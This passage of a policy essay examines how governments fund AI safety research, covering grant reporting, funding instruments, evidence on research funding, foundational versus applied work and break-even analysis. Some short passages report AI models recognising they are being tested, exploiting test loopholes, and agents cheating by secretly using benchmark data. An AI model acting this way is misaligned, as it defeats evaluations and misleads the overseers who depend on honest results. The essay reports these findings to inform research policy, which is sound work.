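- how much of each project is safety research, according to a published definition, with fairness and privacy recorded separately
- the kind of research, using the OECD's types, including "oriented" basic research, with a separate label for routine testing
- staff time and computing costs for work that government bodies do themselves, divided in the same way
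- cash and computing credits as separate amounts
- the number of applications in each category, as well as the number of awards

The last item would help explain the shares. If 2% of an agency's AI money goes to interpretability, its reviewers may be rejecting good proposals, or researchers may not be sending any. More money would help in the first case, but in the second the agency might need to train people or call for proposals on the topic. AISI already publishes some of this information. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so a lack of interest did not limit the funding.

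Grant offices already have most of the information, and an official who has just read a proposal could label it in a few minutes. Applicants shouldn't choose the labels if funding depends on those labels. Two officials could also label a sample of grants independently, and the agency could publish how often they agreed. If they agreed on only seven grants out of ten, a change in the reported share from 12% to 14% would mean little.

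Defence agencies couldn't publish every project, and a testing institute might need to keep some test details secret, though both could still publish totals. The labels would be wrong fairly often, as any labels for this kind of research would be, but outsiders could read the same abstracts and make their own estimates without guessing which grants to include or how much each was worth.

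## Which kinds of funding work, and does it matter that they last?

Two governments could spend the same amount on the same kind of safety research and get very different results, depending on who picks the projects and how long the money lasts. AI safety is too new to have many finished programmes to compare, so the best evidence comes from medicine, energy and defence. Economists studying funding in those fields have compared researchers and firms that received one kind with similar ones that received another kind or none.

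### Six ways to pay for research

Most real programmes mix these instruments, and the entries are generalisations.

| Instrument | Who chooses the work | How fast money moves | Best suited to | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that researchers propose and their peers judge | Applicants, then reviewers | Slowly, often over a year | Foundational research | Reviewers prefer safe projects |
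| Long-lived research centres | The director and senior staff | Slowly at first, then quickly | Foundational research that needs a lasting team | Funders find them hard to close or redirect |
| Programmes run by a manager with a technical goal | The manager | Quickly | Applied and use-inspired research | The manager picks the wrong goal |
| In-house government institutes | The institute's leaders and ministers | Quickly, once it has staff | Testing and other applied work | Politics changes the mission, or low pay drives staff away |
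| Prizes | The sponsor sets the target; contestants choose the method | Only after someone succeeds | Applied research with a measurable result | Someone hits the target without solving the problem |
| Donated computing or model access | The donor sets limits; researchers choose within them | Quickly, if the donor has capacity | Experiments on large models | The donor withdraws, or researchers can't afford staff |

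Peer review is slow. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) reports that health grants from the NIH typically arrive 8 to 20 months after the application. This delay hardly matters for a proof about neural networks, but a proposal to study a particular AI model could be out of date before the money comes. Review committees also tend to be cautious. The Institute for Progress's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) cites studies that found federal funders avoiding risk even when they had a mandate to support innovative work.

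A programme manager can back an idea that a committee would reject. The Institute for Progress reports that Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, considers this a big part of why the agency's model works. But a manager who chooses the wrong goal can waste a whole programme, rather than the single grant a committee would waste with a bad choice.

Prizes work best when anyone can see who has won. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course, and no entrant finished. A year later five did. Few goals in AI safety are as easy to verify. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, so a prize for the top score might go to whoever had the most capable model.

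Centres do not need to be permanent. The Berkeley laboratories that produced Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for spreading computation across many machines, ran on five-year horizons, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Five years is long enough to train a doctoral student and build something substantial, and a planned end date means the funder does not have to argue about whether to close the centre.

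Computing power needs continuing support too. Taufer and colleagues warn that a single purchase of chips could leave researchers with a resource that is "plentiful but obsolete". They add that newcomers need training and support staff to use computing power.

### Evidence from medicine, energy and defence

The best-known evidence for long awards that tolerate early failure is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied biologists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropy. HHMI funds a person rather than a project, for five years, lets the person change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. If it does not renew someone's appointment, it phases out the money over about two years. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)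 is shorter, pays for a specific project, and is much harder to renew after a failure.

Because HHMI picks scientists who already stand out, the economists compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They weighted this comparison group so that both groups had similar records before HHMI made its choice. HHMI's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which is what one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

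The blog Nintil suggests that the effect is so large it may be too good to be true, and notes that Azoulay isn't sure the model can scale beyond a narrow elite. HHMI may also have chosen researchers whose promise doesn't show in their publication records. Its awards differ from NIH grants in length, freedom, leniency and generosity all at once, so the study can't show that an agency would benefit from extending an ordinary three-year grant to five years.

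The evidence on small grants to companies is cleaner. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives a firm up to about $150,000 for nine months of early work, and the firm can then apply for up to $1 million more. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the Energy Department's confidential rankings to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. Azoulay and colleagues later used the same approach to study NIH grants and private patents.

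An early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), a draft of the same research, reported an increase from 10% to 19%. Awards helped most when firms were short of cash. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), a later report on more than 4,500 applicants, found that winners also had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the award.

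The effect on patents is less settled. The 2019 report gives an increase of about 250% in patents weighted by citations, while a review by the US National Academies cites "at least 30 percent" from the 2017 paper. Both figures are positive, but neither is reliable enough to plan a budget around.

The $1 million awards did much worse. Howell found no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue, even though comparing winners with losers without adjusting for rank was likely to overstate the awards' benefits. One reason was that almost 40% of the early winners didn't apply for the larger award, and many of those had already attracted venture capital, as Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The rules barred firms from changing their business strategy or being mostly investor-owned, which put off some of the best candidates.

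The US Air Force accidentally tested how tightly a funder should specify the work. In its usual competitions, it asked for specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. According to NBER, winning an open award raised a firm's chances of getting its technology adopted by the military, attracting venture capital and patenting, while winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these. Open competitions attracted different firms, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because open awards did more even for firms that entered both kinds of competition.

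Under DARPA's model, a manager chooses the problem to work on. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) studied an energy agency that copies this model. It compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with others in a set of 1,287 clean-energy firms. The 25 went on to patent at about twice the rate of similar firms, but they were no more likely than other clean-energy start-ups to survive or be bought. The study also detected no advantage in raising venture capital, though with only 25 funded firms it could easily have missed one.

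Goldstein and colleagues couldn't rule out that ARPA-E's managers were good at picking firms that would have patented anyway. In the same data, firms with small-business awards patented at about half the rate of other clean-energy start-ups, although Howell found, by comparing firms at the cut-off, that those awards increase patenting. The small-business programme evidently attracts a different sort of firm, and in a study without a cut-off, that difference can look like an effect of the money. Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge press release that there is no evidence the ARPA model would suit general science funding.

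These results support giving capable people room to change their plans more clearly than they support any one type of funding. ARPA-E's managers can alter or end a project halfway through, HHMI's scientists can drop a failing idea, and the Air Force's open competitions let firms suggest needs that officials hadn't noticed. The second-stage energy awards, which penalised changes of strategy, had the weakest results.

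### What may not carry over to AI

Most of these studies count patents, papers or venture capital. All three measures would miss the benefit of a test that led a developer not to release a dangerous model.

AI researchers also cost far more than the biologists HHMI appointed. Meta reportedly offered one of them $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of what the UK had planned to spend on its entire AI Security Institute over four years before the additional money in October 2026. A $150,000 award could still make a large difference to a new university group or small non-profit, but it wouldn't tempt many people back from a leading company.

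The bigger difference is that companies own the most capable models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced about 90% of notable AI models in 2024. A biologist with five years of HHMI money can usually pursue a new idea without asking a drug company, but a safety researcher with the same money may need a developer's permission to run an experiment. Theory and work on openly available models don't require that permission. For other research, freedom to choose a question is worth much less without access to the models, so a funder that copies HHMI would also need to arrange access.

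### What happens when the money stops

One argument for sustained funding is that it helps laboratories keep trained people. A doctoral student needs around five years of training, and students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians hold much of a laboratory's knowledge. If a grant lapses, the professor normally keeps their job, but these people may lose theirs. If they leave before new money arrives, the professor has to train replacements.

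Economists have had trouble measuring the effects of funding interruptions because a budget crisis affects every laboratory at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Tham and colleagues instead studied NIH grants that were eventually renewed, comparing laboratories whose money arrived more than 30 days late with those whose money arrived on time. More than a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 were late. Because all the projects had won renewal, the comparison isn't simply between good laboratories and bad ones. The economists then used tax and employment records to compare how much staff careers changed in the two groups.

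In laboratories that had only one such grant, a late renewal raised the chance that a member of staff would stop working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the rise was about 6 points. About half of those who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country. Staff who stayed in work earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a funding gap. The effect on employment lasted at least five years, though the delay might have been only six weeks.

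Funding gaps didn't harm the employment of professors, or of staff in laboratories with several grants, presumably because another grant could cover the staff's salaries. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so a university that waits three months before offering emergency money has probably waited too long.

This is strong evidence that funding gaps are harmful, but it doesn't show that grants should last longer. The NIH could have avoided the damage by deciding on renewals earlier, without making any grants longer. NSF's slow awards in 2026 and the Alignment Project's missing second round are also problems of timing, and both could break up teams even if total spending eventually recovers.

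Biomedicine also differs from AI in the jobs open to people after a funding gap. In the NIH study, a gap made staff *less* likely to work in American industry or government. AI researchers with similar experience would probably have better options, so a gap would hurt them less, but public research would still lose them.

Losing public money can change the research as well as the staff. According to NBER, Babina, Howell and three colleagues found that cuts in federal funding for researchers at 22 universities doubled a researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent and reduced publications, especially basic and highly cited ones. This was partly because private funders, who wanted to own the results, replaced the government. More patents and fewer publications would be a bad outcome for safety research, whose value depends on rival developers using it.

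### Where AI academics go

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched academic papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves from universities sped up around 2017, and most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, established companies. According to an account of the paper in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), people under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older colleagues, and around 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

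After moving to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and patented far more. The job may not have caused all of this change, because they may have moved partly to do work they already wanted to do. A separate study of 143,000 AI researchers, summarised in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that those who spent longer in industry produced less cited and less novel science. An earlier version of that study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), matched people who moved with similar people who stayed.

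It is unclear how bad this is for safety. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found professors divided over fears of a brain drain. A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by the Linux Foundation, counted only 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Some moves add to safety research. Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) reported that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won his field's highest award in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He had been a mathematics professor, so the public loss was to mathematics rather than to safety research.

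Independent scrutiny is harder to replace. Frazier (2026) worries in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. Students also lose the teachers who would have trained them as independent experts.

Longer grants would do little to keep top AI researchers in universities. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. Closing that gap for 20 people would cost about $30 million a year, nearly three times the budget of US CAISI. Industry's computing power also draws researchers away. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there because it is hard to give up industry's resources for a university with very little equipment, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

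Steady funding has a better chance of competing with industry for researchers earlier in their careers. On average, a move to industry raised a researcher's earnings by 63% relative to a move between universities. Some people will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, but fewer will do so if their contract might end soon. Sustained funding can provide job security fairly cheaply, and access to computing power would make the offer more attractive.

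### The case against long commitments

AI changes faster than most fields. A five-year safety programme that began in mid-2021 would have been little more than a year old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with well over three years left to work on questions chosen in advance. Some of those questions, such as why neural networks generalise, would still have been worth studying, but a plan to test the chatbots of 2021 would have been out of date. Long commitments therefore suit foundational research better than applied work, although even a foundational approach can turn out to be a dead end.

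The same people may also keep getting the money. In the energy programme, each award a firm had already won reduced the next award's effect on its patents by 20%. NBER reports that awards to larger firms that won frequently seemed to displace private investment. University laboratories may behave differently, but a funder that renews grants automatically may not find out which grantees have run out of ideas. Requiring researchers to reapply makes them explain what they have achieved and gives the agency a routine opportunity to stop funding them.

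Commitments to existing grantees can also make funding less certain for new applicants. Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 and has promised 80 to existing awards. If the legislature cuts the budget to 80, the agency can make no new awards that year. Had it promised only 40, it could still have spent 40 on new awards, down from 60. In a young field such as AI safety, where many of the best applicants may be newcomers, shutting them out for a year would be a serious loss.

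These are good reasons not to fix a research agenda for five years, but weaker reasons to keep researchers on short contracts, because researchers can change subject when the field does. Defenders of short grants are right that researchers should be accountable, but HHMI also reviews its scientists and drops some of them. It gives them longer to show results, and time to make other arrangements if it drops them.

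### Long support for people, short support for projects

A funder can fund researchers' salaries separately from projects. With £6 million a year, for example, it could spend £4 million on five-year awards for 20 researchers, at £200,000 each, and £2 million on projects that last a year or less. If four of the awards ended each year and a new danger appeared, the funder could redirect the £2 million within a year, along with £800,000 from the awards that were ending, which is nearly half the budget. Many of the researchers could also switch to the new problem without waiting for a grant. If the whole £6 million were in five-year projects with staggered end dates, the funder could redirect only £1.2 million within a year.

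This arrangement would suit AI Forge, which revises its challenges every six months. Teams with secure salaries could take on a new challenge without hiring for it, and researchers whose question needed five years could ignore the revisions. Singapore's five-year plan could work similarly if the government guaranteed funding for core staff at the new centres and left most of the project money uncommitted.

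Agencies also need to prevent gaps at the end of an award. Deciding on renewals six months before the old grant ends would cost less than paying every laboratory that is waiting for a decision. Only about one NIH renewal application in five succeeds in a given year, so most of those payments would go to laboratories about to lose their grants. Unsuccessful teams could then get a modest final payment so that students can finish their degrees and someone can write up the results, including the failures.

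Choosing people is harder in a new field, because few applicants have a record to judge. HHMI could pick biologists who had already done outstanding work, but a mathematician who has just become interested in alignment has nothing comparable to show. A funder that relied on reputation would mostly reward those who arrived early. Small first grants would let newcomers build a record, much as the early energy awards helped firms that were short of cash. The funder could then offer longer support to those who did well. It shouldn't ask them to stick to their original plans, which was the Energy Department's mistake.

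## Should the next dollar go to foundational or applied work?

As Stokes objected, a lot of research seeks both understanding and practical use. But a funder with money for one more project may still have to choose between a six-year attempt to explain why AI models generalise as they do and a one-year effort to build a better test for dangerous knowledge.

### The case for foundational work

Taufer and colleagues argue that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough in AI will come from, so the US government should support many kinds of basic research. They want studies "not focused on near-term applications or on fixing current AI models", and expect progress to stall eventually without them. They doubt that companies will support this research, and the spillover argument supports that doubt.

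Foundational results may also last longer, because an explanation of how training shapes behaviour could apply to many later models. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the American think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) notes that there is still no established theory of how deep learning models generalise. Benchmark scores keep rising, but they don't guarantee reliable performance in the real world.

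Testing has limits that more testing can't remove. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If users send a million such requests in a year, the model might still comply with 1,000 of them. Even that estimate holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in a test as in use.

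The second assumption already looks doubtful for some models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models also exploit loopholes in tests more often than before, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. To judge how much a passed test shows, researchers need a theory of how a model's behaviour in one setting relates to its behaviour in another.

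### The case for applied work

People are already using these systems, and preventing some of the harm requires no new theory. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They consider the science of keeping child sexual abuse images out of AI systems comparatively mature. The main challenges are getting companies to adopt common standards and building safeguards that users can't remove.

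Governments also can't wait for a theory. Regulations and companies' own commitments already require developers to assess risks, so somebody has to write tests, whether or not they are good. There may also be little time to develop safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a danger that testers find in a closed model could appear in a freely available one within a year. Tests are useful even though they can't prove a model safe, because one failure can be enough to prove that it is dangerous.

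Carchidi cites another argument for applied work, from the defence analyst Mary Cummings. Drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, but generative AI had none. Cummings thinks generative AI's developers skipped the middle stage, in which engineers test a working technology in increasingly realistic conditions.

Foundational results may also come too late, or never. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. If that forecast is even roughly right, a project that reports in 2032 will be no help. Mowshowitz, however, suggests stopping the AI companies rather than funding more tests.

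### A simple model of delay

Suppose a project's result would be worth *V* today but will take *t* years to produce. By then it may be useless because developers have switched to a different kind of AI, someone else has solved the problem, or the harm has already happened. If the chance that the result is still useful decays exponentially at a yearly rate *h*, the project's expected value is *V* × e^(−*ht*). At *h* = 0.1 the chance falls by about 10% a year, and at *h* = 0.3 by about 26%.

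A six-year foundational project takes five years longer than a one-year applied project that costs the same, so it is the better use of the money only if its result is worth more than e^(5*h*) times as much.

| Situation | Chance the applied result is still useful | Chance the foundational result is still useful | How many times as much the foundational result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.1 | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |
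| *h* = 0.3 | 74% | 17% | 4.5 |
| *h* = 0.3; AI cuts the foundational project to two years | 74% | 55% | 1.35 |
| *h* = 0.3; AI makes both projects three times as fast | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |
| *h* = 0.9; AI makes both projects three times as fast | 74% | 17% | 4.5 |

A project could plausibly clear even a hurdle of 4.5, since a method that every developer could use for a decade might well be worth five times as much as one good test. But if *h* were 1, the hurdle would be about 150, and almost no six-year project would clear it.

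AI assistance helps foundational work a lot if it cuts the time that work takes from six years to two and changes nothing else. It helps less if applied projects also get faster. If AI also makes the whole field change three times as fast, *h* rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the hurdle returns to 4.5. Faster research is therefore an advantage only if its speed increases more than the rate at which research becomes obsolete.

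Mathematics offers an example of funded work becoming obsolete. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. His project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that an AI system formalised the theorem in September 2026, less than two years later. The money was probably not wasted, since such projects also train people and produce reusable code, but nobody would now award the grant for its original purpose.

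### What the model leaves out

The model uses the same *h* for both projects, which understates the value of foundational work if its results go out of date more slowly. With *h* at 0.1 for the foundational project and 0.3 for the applied one, the hurdle is 1.35 without any help from AI. But the model also assumes that both projects succeed. If the foundational project has a one-in-four chance of producing anything and the applied project has a three-in-four chance, the hurdle triples.

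Nobody knows *h*, and this uncertainty slightly favours long projects. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the foundational result must be worth 2.3 times as much as the applied one, compared with 2.7 times if *h* is certainly 0.2. This is because the long project gains more if change is slow than it loses if change is fast. *V* is even harder to estimate than *h*, and a funder who likes a project can always assume a *V* large enough to justify it.

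Foundational and applied work also depend on each other. Apollo's tests of Claude were much less useful because nobody knew how to interpret them, so a foundational result about tests could make every later evaluation more useful. Theorists also learn which problems matter from the failures testers find.

Diminishing returns matter more than any of this when a funder is dividing a whole budget. Suppose that quadrupling the spending on either kind of work doubles its benefits, and that foundational results are worth three times as much as applied results before allowing for delay. At *h* = 0.3, an applied project is the better choice in a direct comparison, because foundational results would have to be worth 4.5 times as much to make up for the delay. But the funder should still put about 31% of the budget into foundational work, since the first few projects of each kind achieve the most.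 If AI shortened foundational projects to two years, that share would rise to 83%.

The best use of the next dollar therefore depends on how a government already divides its safety budget. Under the first set of numbers, a government that spends 10% of that budget on foundational work should put the next dollar there, while one that spends 60% should put it into applied work. Few governments publish enough information to tell which case applies to them.

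Some research also makes AI more capable, which could raise *h* for everyone. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so applied projects can improve products instead. Foundational research has the same problem. Taufer and colleagues want to know how and why large models scale, and a good answer would help developers build bigger ones.

### How far does AI speed up research?

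The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

Some of this ability already helps foundational safety research. Resolution, a safety start-up, used AI agents to formalise Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that a researcher and agents wrote a 112-page plan, which other agents then carried out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model use, and produced around 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has since used the result to extend a mathematical theory of how models learn, which it hopes will let developers shape what models learn. The work is still far from making chatbots safer,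 but a funder might once have expected it to take years.

For AI research itself, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

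Doubling the pace of progress would require much more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power for training models and running experiments, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If researchers' work and experimental computing matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the speed-up in the work. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Under that assumption, a tenfold speed-up with no extra computing would make discovery about 3.2 times as fast, cutting a six-year project to just under two years.

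That happens to match the optimistic case in the table, but it is an unreliable basis for a public budget. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff give a speed-up of about 12 times. METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. University researchers also don't have Anthropic's unreleased models, and they may gain more in mathematics, which needs few experiments, than in work that involves training large models.

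### Does the speed-up carry over to safety?

It does for problems that researchers can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to choose what to try next. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general ability.

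The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark new to the agents. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

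Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because only the agents could learn from their results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. About 2.4% of the agents' runs involved cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data, though the researchers detected and excluded them. Still, an agency that pays for a year of human work to improve a score on an existing benchmark should now ask why agents can't do it in a week.

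Other safety problems have no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can readily agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they can't. They argue that alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.

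Both foundational and applied work contain tasks of each kind. The examples below are judgements.

| | Crisp | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Prove what a training method guarantees under stated assumptions | Decide whether real models satisfy those assumptions |
| Applied | Make a model resist more attacks on a benchmark | Decide whether the test results justify releasing the model |

AI could also make the fuzzy tasks harder. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be safe or to be secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls below 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken method, they provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance is still at least one in three. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to worsen when copies of one AI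 model write all the papers, because copies with the same training may make the same mistakes. If an AI researcher is trained to win human approval, the errors it still makes may also be the ones people are worst at noticing.

Checking will therefore take up more of the schedule. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every safety result as provisional until other teams have tried hard to break it. Suppose AI can do three years of a six-year project's work ten times as fast, but the other three years are checking and judgement that only people can do. The project would still take 3.3 years, and at *h* = 0.3 its result would have to be worth about twice as much as the applied result.

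Snider is more hopeful and argues that we are lucky AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. On this view, safety researchers have some time to use the new abilities before the worst dangers arrive. But AI developers can use these abilities too, and so far there is better evidence that AI speeds up capabilities research as a whole than that it speeds up safety research.

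People will probably remain most useful for choosing research questions. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects human researchers to keep deciding which measures are worth improving, and notes that it is hard to score whether a safety method will work on smarter models. Mathematicians are reaching a similar view about their field. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants them to decide what should happen to mathematics, not just predict it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

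### What the expert agendas recommend

Governments can find plenty of expert advice on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also calls for better metrology, the science of measurement, because developers who can measure risk precisely can use smaller safety margins.

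In the 2026 edition, Casper and colleagues added society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth area, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. Many of their priorities are applied, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, filtering dangerous material out of training data and sharing incident reports. Others, such as verifying that an AI system supervising other AI systems is trustworthy, need more theory. Casper and colleagues call for more public and private investment but don't say how to divide it.

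Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They make no specific policy recommendations. Taufer and colleagues recommend more and steadier federal money for fundamental AI research, along with shared computing and data. But they don't say what share of total funding should go to fundamental research, and their definition of it includes new kinds of AI as well as safety.

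Carchidi is unusual in naming sums. He proposes $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules, in uses where a failure could hurt people. He also proposes $80 million to $100 million over five years for an NSF institute. The larger sum averages $300 million a year, about 7% of estimated federal spending on AI research in fiscal 2025. It would fund only one approach, though, and would cover both foundational and applied work.

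A government can't learn from a list of priorities how much to spend on each. It could follow a list of ten by giving each priority 10% of the money, or by giving one 91% and the others 1% each. Large groups of experts may avoid recommending proportions because they would have to agree on whose field gets less. They would also need to know how much governments already spend on each priority and how much good a little more would do, and the spending figures mostly don't exist.

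The agendas do overlap on one subject, which is what a model's behaviour in one setting reveals about its behaviour in another. Casper and colleagues want tests that still work when a model recognises them, Taufer and colleagues want to know why models generalise, and Bowkis and colleagues want a theory that predicts when good behaviour on easy tasks will carry over to tasks nobody can check. This research is foundational but has an obvious use, and companies have little reason to pay for findings that might delay their own releases. Testing institutes could also try out partial results as they arrive, so the work could be useful before a six-year project ends. For a government that already pays for routine testing, this research looks like a better use of the next dollar than another benchmark or a theory that nobody plans to test.

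## How much spending could be justified?

How a government should divide a safety budget depends partly on the budget's size, which the expert agendas rarely suggest. Break-even analysis can be used to judge a proposed size when nobody can predict the benefits. It calculates how much good a programme must do to justify its cost. People can then debate whether the programme would do that much good, which is easier than estimating its benefits from scratch.

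### The break-even formula

The main benefit of AI safety research is the harm it prevents. Suppose AI will cause losses of *L*₁ next year, *L*₂ the year after and so on for *n* years, and that the research prevents a fraction *d* of them. With a yearly discount rate of *r*, a programme that costs *C* in today's money repays its cost if

*d* × [*L*₁/(1 + *r*) + *L*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *L*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ] ≥ *C*

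Discounting makes later benefits count for less. At 3%, preventing $100 of harm ten years from now is worth about $74 today.

Losses of $100 billion a year for ten years would be worth $853 billion today at a 3% discount rate. A $10 billion research programme would have to prevent about 1.2% of those losses to cover its cost. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Losses of $100 billion a year could come from a hundred accidents costing $1 billion each, or they could be the average annual loss from a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

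The required fraction changes a lot with the assumptions. The programme costs $10 billion in every row below.

| Assumptions | Value today of the losses it could reduce | Share it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of $100 billion a year | $853 billion | 1.2% |
| Losses of $10 billion a year | $85 billion | 11.7% |
| Losses of $1 billion a year | $8.5 billion | More than all of them |
| $100 billion a year; benefits begin in year six | $395 billion | 2.5% |
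| $100 billion a year; one-in-four chance of success | $853 billion | 4.7% if it succeeds |
| $100 billion a year; both the delay and the one-in-four chance | $395 billion | 10.1% if it succeeds |
| $10 billion a year; both the delay and the one-in-four chance | $40 billion | More than all of them |

The discount rate matters much less. Raising it from 3% to 7% increases the share in the first row only to 1.4%. The time horizon matters more, especially for foundational research. If the losses continue for twenty years and the research helps from year six onwards, it needs to prevent only about 1% of them, which is less than in the first row despite the delay. But its results would have to stay useful for all that time.

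RAND, an American research organisation, has applied break-even analysis to this question. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) examines whether such an investment could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on the Society Speaks discussion page *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). An earlier RAND report, from October 2025, covers what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs, and is listed in RAND's collection *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*.

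### Counting lives

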